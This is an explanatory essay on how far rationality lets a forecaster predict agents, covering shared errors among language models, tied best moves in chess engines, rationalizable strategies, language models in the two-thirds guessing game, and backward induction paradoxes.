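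Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request for a time metaphor with 15 newer models. They found many small groups of answers instead of a second main one, but 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. Among answers with only one metaphor, the figure was 85% and the entropy was about 0.9 bits. A forecaster who knew nothing about a model could therefore guess "river" and usually be right. Time is an unusually easy topic to predict, though, since its answers were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither study shows that more capable models give more similar answers to open-ended requests.

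### Competence or shared training

The idea that capable agents find the best action can explain why models agree on correct answers, but it doesn't easily explain why so many of them compare time to a river. Perhaps they learned in training that people like familiar metaphors, in which case "river" may suit their goal. But they would then agree because training gave them the same goal, and a forecaster would need to know that goal to predict the answer from rationality.

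Shared mistakes are harder to interpret because they may come from the same errors in the models' training data or from similar competence. If two models can each rule out the two least plausible of three wrong options, they will always choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The figures for guessing in Kim and colleagues' comparison assume that all wrong options are equally plausible, so they probably overstate how surprising the agreement is.

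Models from the same company or with the same design tend to make more similar mistakes, which is some direct evidence that shared training makes models alike. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used 15 models' internal activity to judge whether claims were true. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Different families may also share training material. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and others that traces similarities across families to overlapping training text, similar methods of shaping behaviour, and training on other models' outputs. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models also rank outcomes more similarly, and suggest that overlapping training text is the reason.

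A clean test would compare equally capable models with very different training. Goel and colleagues note that making a model less similar to others without making it less capable is an unsolved problem. Until someone runs such a test, we can't say how much of the convergence comes from capability.

Either cause helps a forecaster who can't work out the right answer but can run another model. But if the models agree because of shared training, the method may fail on a model with different training. It also works less well when the model being predicted is more capable than the forecaster's. If the forecaster's model is right 70% of the time and the other is right 90% of the time, then on at least 20% of all questions the other is right and the forecaster's is wrong. Their answers can therefore match at most 80% of the time, however similar their training. Kim and colleagues found this effect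 when they used models to mark other models' answers. The markers scored more accurate models too low, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever they had got the question wrong themselves.

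## Several best actions and ties between them

Two agents that never make mistakes can still choose different actions, because there are often several best actions. We can predict an action from rationality alone only if there is one best action. If two perfect players each pick at random among k best moves, they make the same move one time in k. A forecaster who can find all k moves still predicts the right one only one time in k.

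Laskos (2019), in *Why all Lc0 runs result in such similarity of quiet moves selection?*, calculated how often chess players would choose the same move when some positions have two best moves. If 60% of positions have one best move and the other 40% have two, two perfect players agree on 60% + 40%/2 = 80% of moves. If one of them instead finds the best move in only 70% of the positions that have one, and plays one of the two best moves in 80% of the rest, they agree on 0.7 × 60% + 0.8 × 40%/2 = 58% of moves.

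As the weaker player improves, agreement can rise from 58% to at most 80%. Even at 80%, the chance of predicting ten moves in a row correctly is only about 11%, assuming the forecasts are independent.

Having several best actions is different from having several equilibria. In a game with several equilibria, each player may have only one best action, but which action that is depends on what the others do.

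### Perfect play with few pieces

Laskos made up the 60% and 40%, but in chess positions with few pieces we can check how common ties are. Programmers have solved every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, by working backwards from finished games. An endgame tablebase stores whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, there are about 424 trillion positions with seven pieces.

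By this standard, a move is a mistake only if it gives away a win or a draw. Moves that keep the result are tied if the player cares only about the result and expects perfect replies. In a lost position, all legal moves are tied because no move can make the result worse.

Haworth, Bleicher and van der Heijden (2011), in *Uniqueness in chess studies*, used tablebases to check 234,634 positions with at most six pieces. The positions came from chess studies, which are puzzles that ask White to win or to draw:

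| | White has to win | White has to draw |
|---|---|---|
| Only one move keeps the result | 52.9% | 87.8% |
| Several moves win, but one is fastest | 37.4% | – |
| Several moves are tied for best | 9.7% | 12.2% |

A player who only wants to win has a tie between several best moves in 47% of the winning positions, while one who wants to win as fast as possible has a tie in fewer than 10%. The more precise goal removes most of the ties, but this only helps a forecaster who knows the player has that goal. The composers' solutions use a slower winning move in 9,832 of the positions. Composers try to make their solutions unique, so ties are probably more common in ordinary endings.

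Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, looked at endings from real games. Positions with only one correct move were common, and so were positions with only one wrong move. A simple formula roughly described how often players went wrong. It treats each correct move as c times as likely as each wrong one, where c is about 15 for amateurs playing online and about 100 for top tournament players. For a position with ten legal moves, the formula gives:

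| Correct moves | Amateur plays one of them | Top player plays one of them | Forecaster names the amateur's move | Forecaster names the top player's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 91.7% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 99.0% | 18.8% | 19.8% |
| 9 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

A top player is much easier to predict than an amateur when only one move is correct, but hardly easier when nine are. Real players prefer some correct moves to others, though, so a forecaster who knows their habits can predict them more accurately than this comparison suggests.

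Strong engines make almost no mistakes in the simplest endings. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela on more than 20 million positions with four pieces. An early version of its neural network, playing without search, gave away a win or a draw in 10% of them. A much stronger version made mistakes in 0.2%. With a brief search, that version made only 714 mistakes, about one in 29,000 positions.

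Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two engines' networks on endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela's rates were 1.32% and 1.07%. A short search greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in the four-piece endings where the researchers tried it. Modern engines play these endings so well that tablebases hardly help them. Jouni (2025), in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, quotes a test of 50,000 games in which six-piece tablebases made no clear difference to Stockfish's results.

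Haque, Sadmine and their colleagues counted a move as correct if it kept the result. A forecaster with a tablebase can therefore be almost sure that a strong engine will play one of the correct moves, but may not know which.

### How often engines agree

We can't count the best moves in positions with many pieces, but we can measure how often different engines choose the same move. In 2019 the chess site rebel13.nl reported a test of 135 engines on 8,238 positions, in which each engine looked only one move ahead. Engines that seemed to have no common origin chose the same move in about one position in three, which suggests that a typical position had about three sensible moves. In *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum*, Whittington and Schröder repeated the test on 160,000 positions from all stages of the game and found similar relationships between the engines.

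An engine that looks only one move ahead often misjudges a position, so some of the disagreements are mistakes and there may be fewer than three equally good moves. When Laskos gave engines a tenth of a second per move, most unrelated pairs agreed on 35% to 52% of moves. With more time, Stockfish agreed with Leela on over 55% of moves, up from about 49%, but agreed less with other conventional engines.

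Three Leela networks from separate training runs agreed with one another on 71% to 75% of moves. Laskos wondered whether this meant the strongest move was nearly always unique, even in quiet positions, but the networks' shared design and search method may also explain the agreement. In the same discussion, Ferdy used Stockfish to compare the best and second-best moves in the test positions and found a gap of less than a quarter of a pawn in about 60% of them. The programmer who made the test deliberately chose positions with several close options, so this figure may be too high for chess in general.

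*How much do strong bots agree on moves?* (lightvector, 2020) compares the Go program KataGo's choices with AlphaGo's moves in a game against the champion Ke Jie. KataGo's first choice matched 48 of AlphaGo's 61 moves, and its first or second choice matched 58. It matched only 29 of Ke Jie's 60 moves. AlphaGo's training had started from human games and KataGo's had not, so shared training games can't explain their agreement. But this was only one game, and lightvector thought it was a simple one for such strong programs.

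Ties also limit how accurately a model can predict an engine's moves. Monroe and colleagues trained networks to predict the moves Leela chose when playing against itself. They noted that the best possible accuracy was well below 100%, partly because Leela's choices in these games involved chance and partly because some positions have several best moves.

### Options that are almost as good

Exact ties are rare when an agent chooses a price, a time or an amount, but options close to the best one are often almost as good. Decision analysts call this a flat maximum. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) says that people had rediscovered it "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". The paper concerns experiments that pay volunteers for accurate answers, where a volunteer could often change an answer considerably and expect to lose very little money.

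The Brier score also penalizes small forecasting errors only slightly. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 60% gets an average score of 0.22, barely worse than the 0.21 of a forecaster who knows the bias. Someone paid by this score has little reason to work out whether 60% or 70% is right.

For another example, suppose Ben's bakery has closed, so Ana can choose her opening time without thinking about him. Her daily profit in pounds is

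200 − 2(t − 7)²

where t is the hour at which she opens. Seven o'clock is best and earns her £200. Opening an hour early or late costs her £2, or 1% of her profit, and opening two hours early or late costs £8.

If Ana reduced her error from an hour to six minutes, her loss would fall from £2 to 2p. Her profit would rise by less than 1%, but her opening time would become much easier to predict.

A flat maximum also makes the forecast sensitive to small errors about the agent's goal. Suppose Ana values each extra hour in bed at £4, but the forecaster thinks she cares only about profit. Her utility is then

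200 − 2(t − 7)² + 4(t − 7)

which is highest at eight o'clock. The forecaster predicts seven and is wrong by an hour, although the forecast of her profit is only £2 too high. If profit fell ten times as steeply on either side of seven, with 20 in place of 2 in the formula, the same wish for sleep would delay her by only six minutes.

When the options are separate, a small error in estimating their values can change the forecast completely. If a chess player slightly prefers one of two nearly equal moves, a forecaster who misjudges the moves by a tenth of a pawn may predict a move on the wrong side of the board.

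But agents don't necessarily choose at random among options that are almost equally good. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that when several statistical models perform about equally well, people can save money and effort by choosing one that is simple to build and use. A forecaster who knows what is convenient for Ana, such as when her bus arrives, may be able to predict when she will open.

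### Picking and choosing

Philosophers often discuss exact ties using the story of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey that stands halfway between two equal piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. A rational donkey would not starve, because it has a good reason to eat one of the piles even though it has no reason to choose the left one over the right.

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, which we do when we have a reason to prefer one option, from picking, which we do when we are indifferent between the options but would rather have one of them than none. A shopper picks when she takes one of many identical tins of soup from a shelf. A forecaster who assumes that she is rational can predict that she will take a tin, but not which one. A cleverer shopper would be no easier to predict, because further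 thought would not give her a reason to prefer one tin. Tossing a coin would not spare her from picking, since she would first have to pick which tin to assign to heads.

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz denied that perfect ties occur. He argued that no line through a donkey standing between two equally good piles of hay could divide the whole universe into matching halves, so some difference, perhaps one the donkey doesn't notice, will always incline it one way. Even if he was right, a difference can cause the donkey to go left without giving it a reason to. Since both piles are equally good for the donkey, a forecaster would have to study the donkey itself to make use of that difference.

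Options can also be hard to rank without being tied. Someone deciding whether to become a doctor or a violinist may think that neither career is better, but that they aren't exactly equal either. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. If two tins of soup are tied, taking 5p off the price of one makes it the better buy. If an extra £100 a year for violinists doesn't settle the choice of career, the careers were not tied. Some philosophers call such options incomparable.

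A small incentive can therefore make a tied choice easy to predict, but it may not make a choice between incomparable options any more predictable. This suggests another explanation for why the language models in Elena Ajayi's experiment often failed to choose an improved version of an option they had chosen before. An agent that finds two options incomparable could switch between them like this without contradicting itself.

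### Rules for breaking ties

An agent that always breaks ties the same way is as predictable as one with a single best action, if the forecaster knows the rule. For example, a shopper may always take the nearest tin, and a program may always take the first of the best moves on its list.

Chess engines that use tablebases need a rule for choosing among equally good moves. Stockfish finds all the moves that keep the win or draw and then searches among them, according to its documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*. Another engine could play the move that leads to the fastest checkmate, or to the fastest capture or pawn move. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases* warns that going for the fastest capture or pawn move can look very unnatural, and suggests that an engine do it only when it has stopped making progress. Tamplin and Haworth's *Chess Endgames* recommends alternatives to the fastest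 mate. Engines with different rules can win the same position with different moves. A forecaster might learn which rule an engine follows from its documentation or from watching it play, but not from knowing more about chess.

Some apparent ties disappear when we describe the agent's situation more fully. Anderson and colleagues point out that two moves may both lead to a draw with perfect play, but one may make a human opponent more likely to make a mistake. A player who hopes to win will prefer that move. A forecaster can then predict it from the player's rationality, but must also know what the player expects of the opponent.

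A forecaster can also learn a tie-breaking rule from an agent's past choices. When language models had to choose between two investments that they valued equally, they often chose by the order in which the options appeared. But a rule learned from past choices may stop working when the agent changes. In the rebel13.nl test, Stockfish versions released about a year apart chose the same move 74% of the time, while versions about nine years apart agreed only 39% of the time, hardly more often than unrelated engines. Stockfish became much stronger over those years, so some of the changes in its moves corrected mistakes, but others may only have replaced one good move with another.

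## What common knowledge of rationality implies about play

In a game, an agent's best action depends on what the others do, so it has to predict them while they are trying to predict it. If the rules, the payoffs and every player's rationality are common knowledge, a forecaster can sometimes work out what everyone will do, but often can't.

### Removing dominated strategies

Suppose Ana and Ben, the two bakers, compete on price. Each charges £3, £4 or £5 for a loaf that costs £1 to bake, and 60 customers each buy one loaf a day. At equal prices, each bakery gets 30 customers. A bakery that is £1 cheaper than the other gets 50 of the 60, and one that is £2 cheaper gets 55. Their daily profits in pounds, with Ana's first, are:

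| | Ben charges £3 | Ben charges £4 | Ben charges £5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana charges £3** | 60, 60 | 100, 30 | 110, 20 |
| **Ana charges £4** | 30, 100 | 90, 90 | 150, 40 |
| **Ana charges £5** | 20, 110 | 40, 150 | 120, 120 |

One strategy strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other players do. For Ana, charging £4 strictly dominates charging £5, because it earns her more in every column. A rational Ana will therefore not charge £5, and neither will a rational Ben, whose position is the same.

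A price of £4 is the best reply to £5, but once we cross out £5 for both bakers, £3 strictly dominates £4. Charging £3 earns Ana 60 instead of 30 if Ben charges £3, and 100 instead of 90 if he charges £4. That leaves only £3 for either of them. Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination of dominated strategies.

Each round requires the players to know more. To rule out £5 for herself, Ana only has to be rational. To rule out £4, she also has to know Ben's profits and know that he is rational. In a game with more rounds, she might have to know that Ben knows that she is rational, and so on. Common knowledge of rationality is enough for any number of rounds. A forecaster who has the table and can assume this common knowledge can predict both prices, even though each baker would earn twice as much if they both charged £5.

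### When rationality leaves several possibilities

Elimination doesn't always remove anything. Zambrano (2004), in *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology*, uses a game in which Ann and Bob do well only if their choices match:

| | Bob chooses c | Bob chooses d |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses C** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann chooses D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

C is better for Ann if she thinks Bob is more than 25% likely to choose c, and D is better if she thinks he is less likely than that. Neither of her options dominates the other, and the same is true for Bob. Two rational people could end up with nothing if Ann chooses C because she expects c and Bob chooses d because he expects D.

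In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently described which strategies common knowledge of rationality allows in general. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other players will do. That belief may include only strategies that the others could justify in the same way, and so on. In two-player games, the rationalizable strategies are the ones that survive iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies, including those dominated only by a random mixture of other strategies.

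Some rationalizable strategies are not part of any Nash equilibrium. An example comes from a version of matching pennies in which each player may show heads, show tails, or stay out and keep £2. If both show a coin, Ana gets £3 when the coins match and Ben gets £3 when they differ. A player who shows a coin while the other stays out gets nothing.

| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails | Ben stays out |
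|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana shows heads** | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ana shows tails** | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Ana stays out** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the only equilibrium, both stay out. If Ben were equally likely to show either side, Ana would win £1.50 on average by showing a coin, which is less than the £2 she could keep. If one side were more likely, the loser would want to change strategy.

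But Ana can still rationally show heads if she expects Ben to show heads. He would do that if he expected her to show tails. She would show tails if she expected tails from him, and he would show tails if he expected her to show heads. The chain is now back at Ana showing heads, so it can repeat forever without either player being irrational or doubting that the other is rational. A forecaster who knows only that rationality is common knowledge can't exclude any of the nine cells in the table.

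### From a shared prediction to an equilibrium

In his doctoral thesis, Nash gave an argument for expecting an equilibrium anyway, but he left it out of the published version. *Nash Equilibrium* (Giocoli, 2004) quotes the missing passage, in which Nash asks what a rational prediction of a game would be like. He assumed that the prediction "should be unique", that the players could work it out and use it, and that knowing it would not lead anyone to act against it.

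Suppose the prediction for the coin game were that Ana shows heads and Ben shows tails. Ana could work this out and would show tails instead to win £3, so the prediction would be wrong. If there is one rational prediction that everyone can work out, it must be an equilibrium.

The argument assumes that such a prediction exists. In Ann and Bob's game, C with c and D with d both pass Nash's test, so a forecaster can't use it to choose between them. Nash applied the argument only to games with what he called a solution, in which players can take their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. Ann and Bob can't, because C with d would leave them both with nothing. Nash called this justification of equilibrium "rationalistic and idealizing", and he also offered another, in which players learn from experience.

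*Epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions on players' knowledge that guarantee an equilibrium. A player's "conjecture" is the set of probabilities that player gives to the other players' actions. In a two-player game, if both players know the payoffs, both are rational and know that both are, and each knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. These conditions require only mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows something but may not know that the others know it.

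If Ana knows Ben's payoffs, that he is rational and what he expects her to do, she will expect only actions that are best for him given that expectation. If Ben knows the same about Ana, his expectations are limited in the same way, so each expects only best replies to what the other expects. In the coin game, Ana shows heads because she expects heads from Ben. If Ben knew this, he would expect heads from her and show tails. If Ana knew that he expected heads, she could no longer expect him to show heads.

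Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are stronger for three or more players. The payoffs and the players' rationality still need only be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must be common knowledge. The players also need a common prior, so that their beliefs differ only because their information does. Without these conditions, Ana and Ben might disagree about what a third baker will do, and in an equilibrium they must assign the same probabilities to that baker's actions.

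Aumann and Brandenburger assume that the players know each other's conjectures and do not derive this from rationality. Ana can't work out Ben's conjecture just from knowing that he is rational, because a rational Ben could hold any one of several. She has to learn it some other way, perhaps from a conversation, a local custom or his past behaviour. A forecaster who predicts an equilibrium in such a game is assuming that the players have somehow learned each other's conjectures.

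Zambrano doubts that players can always reason their way to an equilibrium. In one example, two firms each decide how much to produce. Each assumes that its rival will produce a fixed amount whatever the rival believes, but both firms' output depends on their beliefs. If both correct this mistake, their decision rules become more complicated, and each again assumes that the other's rule is simpler than it is. They may still produce the equilibrium amounts, but each will be wrong about how the other decides. Zambrano shows that similar problems arise in many games if players consider a wide enough range of ways the others might decide.

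### Guessing two-thirds of the average

One game that elimination does solve has been popular with experimenters. Everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 66.7. If nobody guesses more than 66.7, the target can't be above 44.4, and if nobody guesses more than that, it can't be above 29.6. After n rounds, the highest remaining guess is

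100 × (2/3)ⁿ

After 12 rounds, the highest remaining number is below 1, and no number above 0 survives every round. If players may choose only whole numbers, everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium in a large group.

The argument needs a slightly stronger assumption than in the bakery example. A guess of 90 can win if everyone else guesses 100, but a lower guess would win too. Because a lower guess is never worse than 90 and is sometimes better, we have to assume that players avoid guesses like 90, and that this is also common knowledge.

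In 1995, the economist Rosemarie Nagel published an influential experiment on the game with groups of 15 to 18 students. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) gives the average guess as 36.7. Nobody in these groups, or in others that had to guess half the average, chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. In a 1997 Financial Times contest, readers guessed about 19 on average, and the winning number was 13. Experts also stay well above 0. In later experiments with groups of 18, audiences at game theory conferences guessed 19.0 on average, compared with 29.3 for first-year economics students.

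We can't tell from these results whether people fail to find the equilibrium or find it but doubt that others will. A two-player version helps to separate these explanations, because the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 50, for example, the target is 23.3. A guess of 0 therefore can't lose, yet only 10% of students and 37% of people at economics and psychology conferences chose it. Many people's high guesses must be due partly to their own reasoning, and not only to doubts about other players.

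The level-k model is a common way to describe such limited reasoning. Level-0 players don't think about the others, and in this game they guess 50 on average. Level-1 players assume that everyone else is at level 0, so they guess two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. Level-2 players assume that everyone else is at level 1 and guess 22.2, and level-3 players guess 14.8. A forecaster who knows how many players are at each level can predict the spread of guesses, but has to learn those numbers from data about people, because they don't follow from rationality alone.

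A rational player who expects ordinary opponents should not choose 0. Suppose 17 people guess 36.7 on average, as Nagel's students did, and an 18th player wants to hit the target exactly. The best choice is about 24, allowing for the effect of the player's own guess on the average. If the other 17 were like the conference audiences, the best choice would be about 12. A guess of 0 would be correct only if the others were likely to guess 0 or very close to it.

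To predict this player, a forecaster has to know what the player believes about the others. Greater capability may help the player judge them correctly, but that won't necessarily bring the player's guess closer to 0. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an experiment by David Gill and others that distinguished cognitive ability from good judgment. People with higher cognitive ability moved towards 0. Those with better judgment chose lower numbers on average than those with worse judgment, but were less inclined to choose 0.

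### Language models in the guessing game

Alekseenko and colleagues gave five language models descriptions of the people in earlier experiments and asked each model to play against them, 50 times per description. The table shows the average guesses in groups of 18. The second row is the best guess for a player whose opponents guess as the people in the original experiments did on average:

| | Undergraduates from various faculties | First-year economics students | Game theory conference audiences |
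|---|---|---|---|
| People's average guess | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Best guess against them | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

All five models chose lower numbers against the conference audiences than against the students. But they chose higher numbers against the economics students than against the mixed undergraduates, although the real economics students had guessed lower than the mixed undergraduates. The instructions told each model that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, so some models may have been imitating their opponents instead of trying to beat them.

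In the two-player game, a guess of 0 can't lose, but the models' average guesses against economics students ranged from 18.7 to 26.0, so they made much the same mistake as most people.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models, telling them that they were playing against humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". Each model played 50 times against each kind of opponent. Five of them show the range of average guesses:

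| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.2 | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19.0 | 13.5 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Most of the more advanced models guessed around 20 against humans and much less against AI models. A forecaster who expected GPT-5 to play the equilibrium would be almost exactly right when its opponents were AI models and wrong by about 21 when they were humans. The less capable GPT-4.1 nano guessed closer to 0 against humans, which would be a poor guess against people like Nagel's students.

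Kim interprets the lower guesses against "AI models like you" as a sign of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models have read about this game, which Kim named in the instructions, and have learned to associate AI with rational play. Guessing 0 is not always right against AI models. In a large group of copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the target would be about 31, so a guess of 0 would probably lose.

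People also expect language models to play closer to the equilibrium than other people. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play in groups of three for a £3 prize. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share choosing 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Practice may explain some of the change, because everyone played against other students first. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0, while four expected them to cooperate and share the prize.

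Both models guessed 50. The students who chose 0 would still have won, because two guesses of 50 and one of 0 make the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. They chose a winning action even though their prediction that the models would guess 0 was as far off as a prediction of 100.

A model can also be very predictable without being close to the equilibrium or the best guess against people. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Guesses generally fell as the models grew from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, apart from an irregular result at 3 billion. But the largest model, with 32 billion, guessed 44.4 almost every time, even when Teo increased the randomness of its answers. This is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, the highest guess that survives two rounds of elimination. A forecaster would learn this habit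 after a few games, but could not have deduced it by assuming the model was rational.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) uses one new game and altered versions of three known ones, because models may have read about the guessing game. In one of these, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly two units less than the other gets 24 extra, and one who asks for one less gets eight extra. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on.

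When Zhang and Sarkar described the opponent's level, three of the four models chose the correct reply in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the model and the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was correct only about half the time, mostly because it stopped one step too early. The models did worse in some games when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 past moves. When those moves contained little randomness, accuracy was 81% to 91% in the money game, but even then it was at most 18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game. The models could usually find the best reply when they knew the opponent's level, but they often could not infer that level from past moves.

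## Backward induction and its paradoxes

When players take turns, a forecaster can work out what a rational player would do on the last move, use that to work out the move before it, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this backward induction. Programmers use the same method to build chess tablebases, where it finds perfect play. In some other games, it predicts moves that leave both players worse off and that people seldom make.

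The best-known example is the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. (The name comes from a version with 100 moves.) Ana and Ben take turns, and whoever's turn it is can stop the game or continue. The payoffs below come from *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009), an experiment with chess players, shortened here from six moves to four:

| The game stops at | Who decides | Ana gets | Ben gets |
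|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | Ana | $4 | $1 |
| Move 2 | Ben | $2 | $8 |
| Move 3 | Ana | $16 | $4 |
| Move 4 | Ben | $8 | $32 |
| Nobody stops | – | $64 | $16 |

Suppose each of them cares only about their own money. At move 4, Ben gets $32 if he stops and $16 if he continues, so he will stop. Ana can foresee this, so she will stop at move 3, where she gets $16 if she stops and only $8 if she lets Ben stop next. At move 2, Ben prefers $8 now to the $4 he would get when Ana stops, and at move 1, Ana prefers $4 to $2. The prediction is that Ana stops at once, although each of them would get 16 times as much if neither ever stopped.

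According to *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025), stopping immediately is the only equilibrium outcome for any payoffs that give each player more for stopping than for letting the other player stop at the next move. If the players planned to stop any later, whoever moved just before the planned stop would do better to stop first.

Ties can prevent backward induction from giving a single prediction, though. If Ben got $32 at move 4 whether he stopped or continued, Ana could not work out what he would do, or therefore what she should do at move 3. A single prediction is guaranteed only if no player is indifferent between two results that could still follow from their own move.

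### The same reasoning in repeated games

If the two bakers can charge only £3 or £4 for a loaf, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by charging £3 whatever the other charges, but both are worse off when they both charge £3 than when they both charge £4. Charging £4 is called cooperating and charging £3 defecting.

If the bakers know they will play for exactly ten days, both will defect on the tenth, because they will have no future cooperation to protect. Nothing they do on the ninth day can change that, so they will defect then as well. The same argument applies to every earlier day. Each baker earns £600 over the ten days, although each could have earned £900.

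Reinhard Selten's chain store paradox of 1978 has the same structure. A chain has shops in 20 towns, and a local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open. The chain can respond with a price war or share the market. A price war costs the chain more in that town than sharing does, but it might deter later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain will share. The 19th rival can work out that the last rival will therefore open whatever happens, so the chain has no reason to fight in the 19th town either. By backward induction, all 20 rivals open and the chain never fights, although most people would expect a few early price wars to deter the others.

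### What a surprise would mean

In the centipede game, Ana stops at move 1 because she predicts that Ben would stop at move 2. But Ben chooses only if Ana has continued, which a rational Ana was not supposed to do. If she does continue, he has to decide which of his assumptions was wrong. Ana may have slipped, she may want him to have more money, or she may be hoping that he will continue too.

His best move depends on the explanation. If he continues, he gives up a certain $8 for either $4, if Ana stops, or $32, if she continues again and he then stops at move 4. Continuing is worth it if he thinks the chance that she will continue is more than one in seven.

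If Ana expects Ben to reason like this, she may do better to continue at move 1 even if she is perfectly rational and selfish. She would risk $2 of her $4 for a chance to stop at move 3 with $16, which again is worth it if the chance is more than one in seven. But if Ben knows that a selfish Ana might do this, her continuing at move 1 is weaker evidence that she will continue again, so he has more reason to stop.

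The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome in games without payoff ties where every player can see all earlier moves. In his definition, a player is rational if, at every move they might have to make, they don't know of another strategy that would do better from there on. This includes moves the player knows will never happen.

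The proof follows the steps of backward induction. A rational Ben would stop at move 4. Ana knows he is rational, so she would stop at move 3. Ben knows that she is rational and that she knows he is, so he would stop at move 2. As in the elimination of dominated strategies, each step requires another layer of knowledge. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) also shows that Aumann's assumption is consistent. Players can have common knowledge of rationality in any of these games, for example when they all know that everyone will follow backward induction. In the centipede game, Ana then stops at move 1, so Ben never has to explain why she continued.

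Aumann did not find the prediction natural. Levitt and colleagues report that he thought most people would say that "if this is rationality, they want none of it".

The economist Philip Reny objected that the assumption can't hold after an unexpected move. Suppose Ana and Ben both start out believing that they are rational, that each believes this of the other, and so on. If Ana continues at move 1, they can't go on sharing that belief, so nothing requires Ben to follow backward induction afterwards. Continuing at move 1 can then be rational for Ana. This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, which assumes knowledge rather than belief, because only a belief can turn out to be false.

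According to the survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, several theorists, including the economist Ken Binmore, concluded that the standard models are incomplete. The models leave out why a player might depart from rational play, which Ben needs to know to interpret Ana's move. If she continued at move 1 because of a random slip, that slip gives him no reason to expect another at move 3, but if she continued because she is generous, he should expect her to continue again.

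The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved what looks like the opposite of Aumann's theorem. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* describes a 1998 round table at which both men presented their results. Aumann stated that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward induction solution, and Stalnaker stated that it does not. Both were right, although they appeared to be using the same definitions. A player is substantively rational if, at every move they might have to make, they would choose rationally if they got there. Halpern found that Aumann and Stalnaker differed over what players would believe when they reached such a move.

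For example, Ana and Ben play a three-move game. They each get $2 if Ana stops at move 1, $1 if Ben stops at move 2, nothing if Ana stops at move 3, and $3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, nobody stops. Ana would continue at move 3 to get $3 instead of nothing, so Ben should continue at move 2 and Ana at move 1.

Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana will stop at move 1 and that Ben would stop at move 2. If Ana continued, Ben would see her give up $2 when she could expect only $1. He might decide that she makes bad mistakes and would probably throw away the $3 as well, in which case he should stop and take his $1. Ana knows he would react this way, so she is right to stop at move 1. Each of them would choose sensibly at every move, given what they would believe at that point, yet they get $2 each instead of $3.

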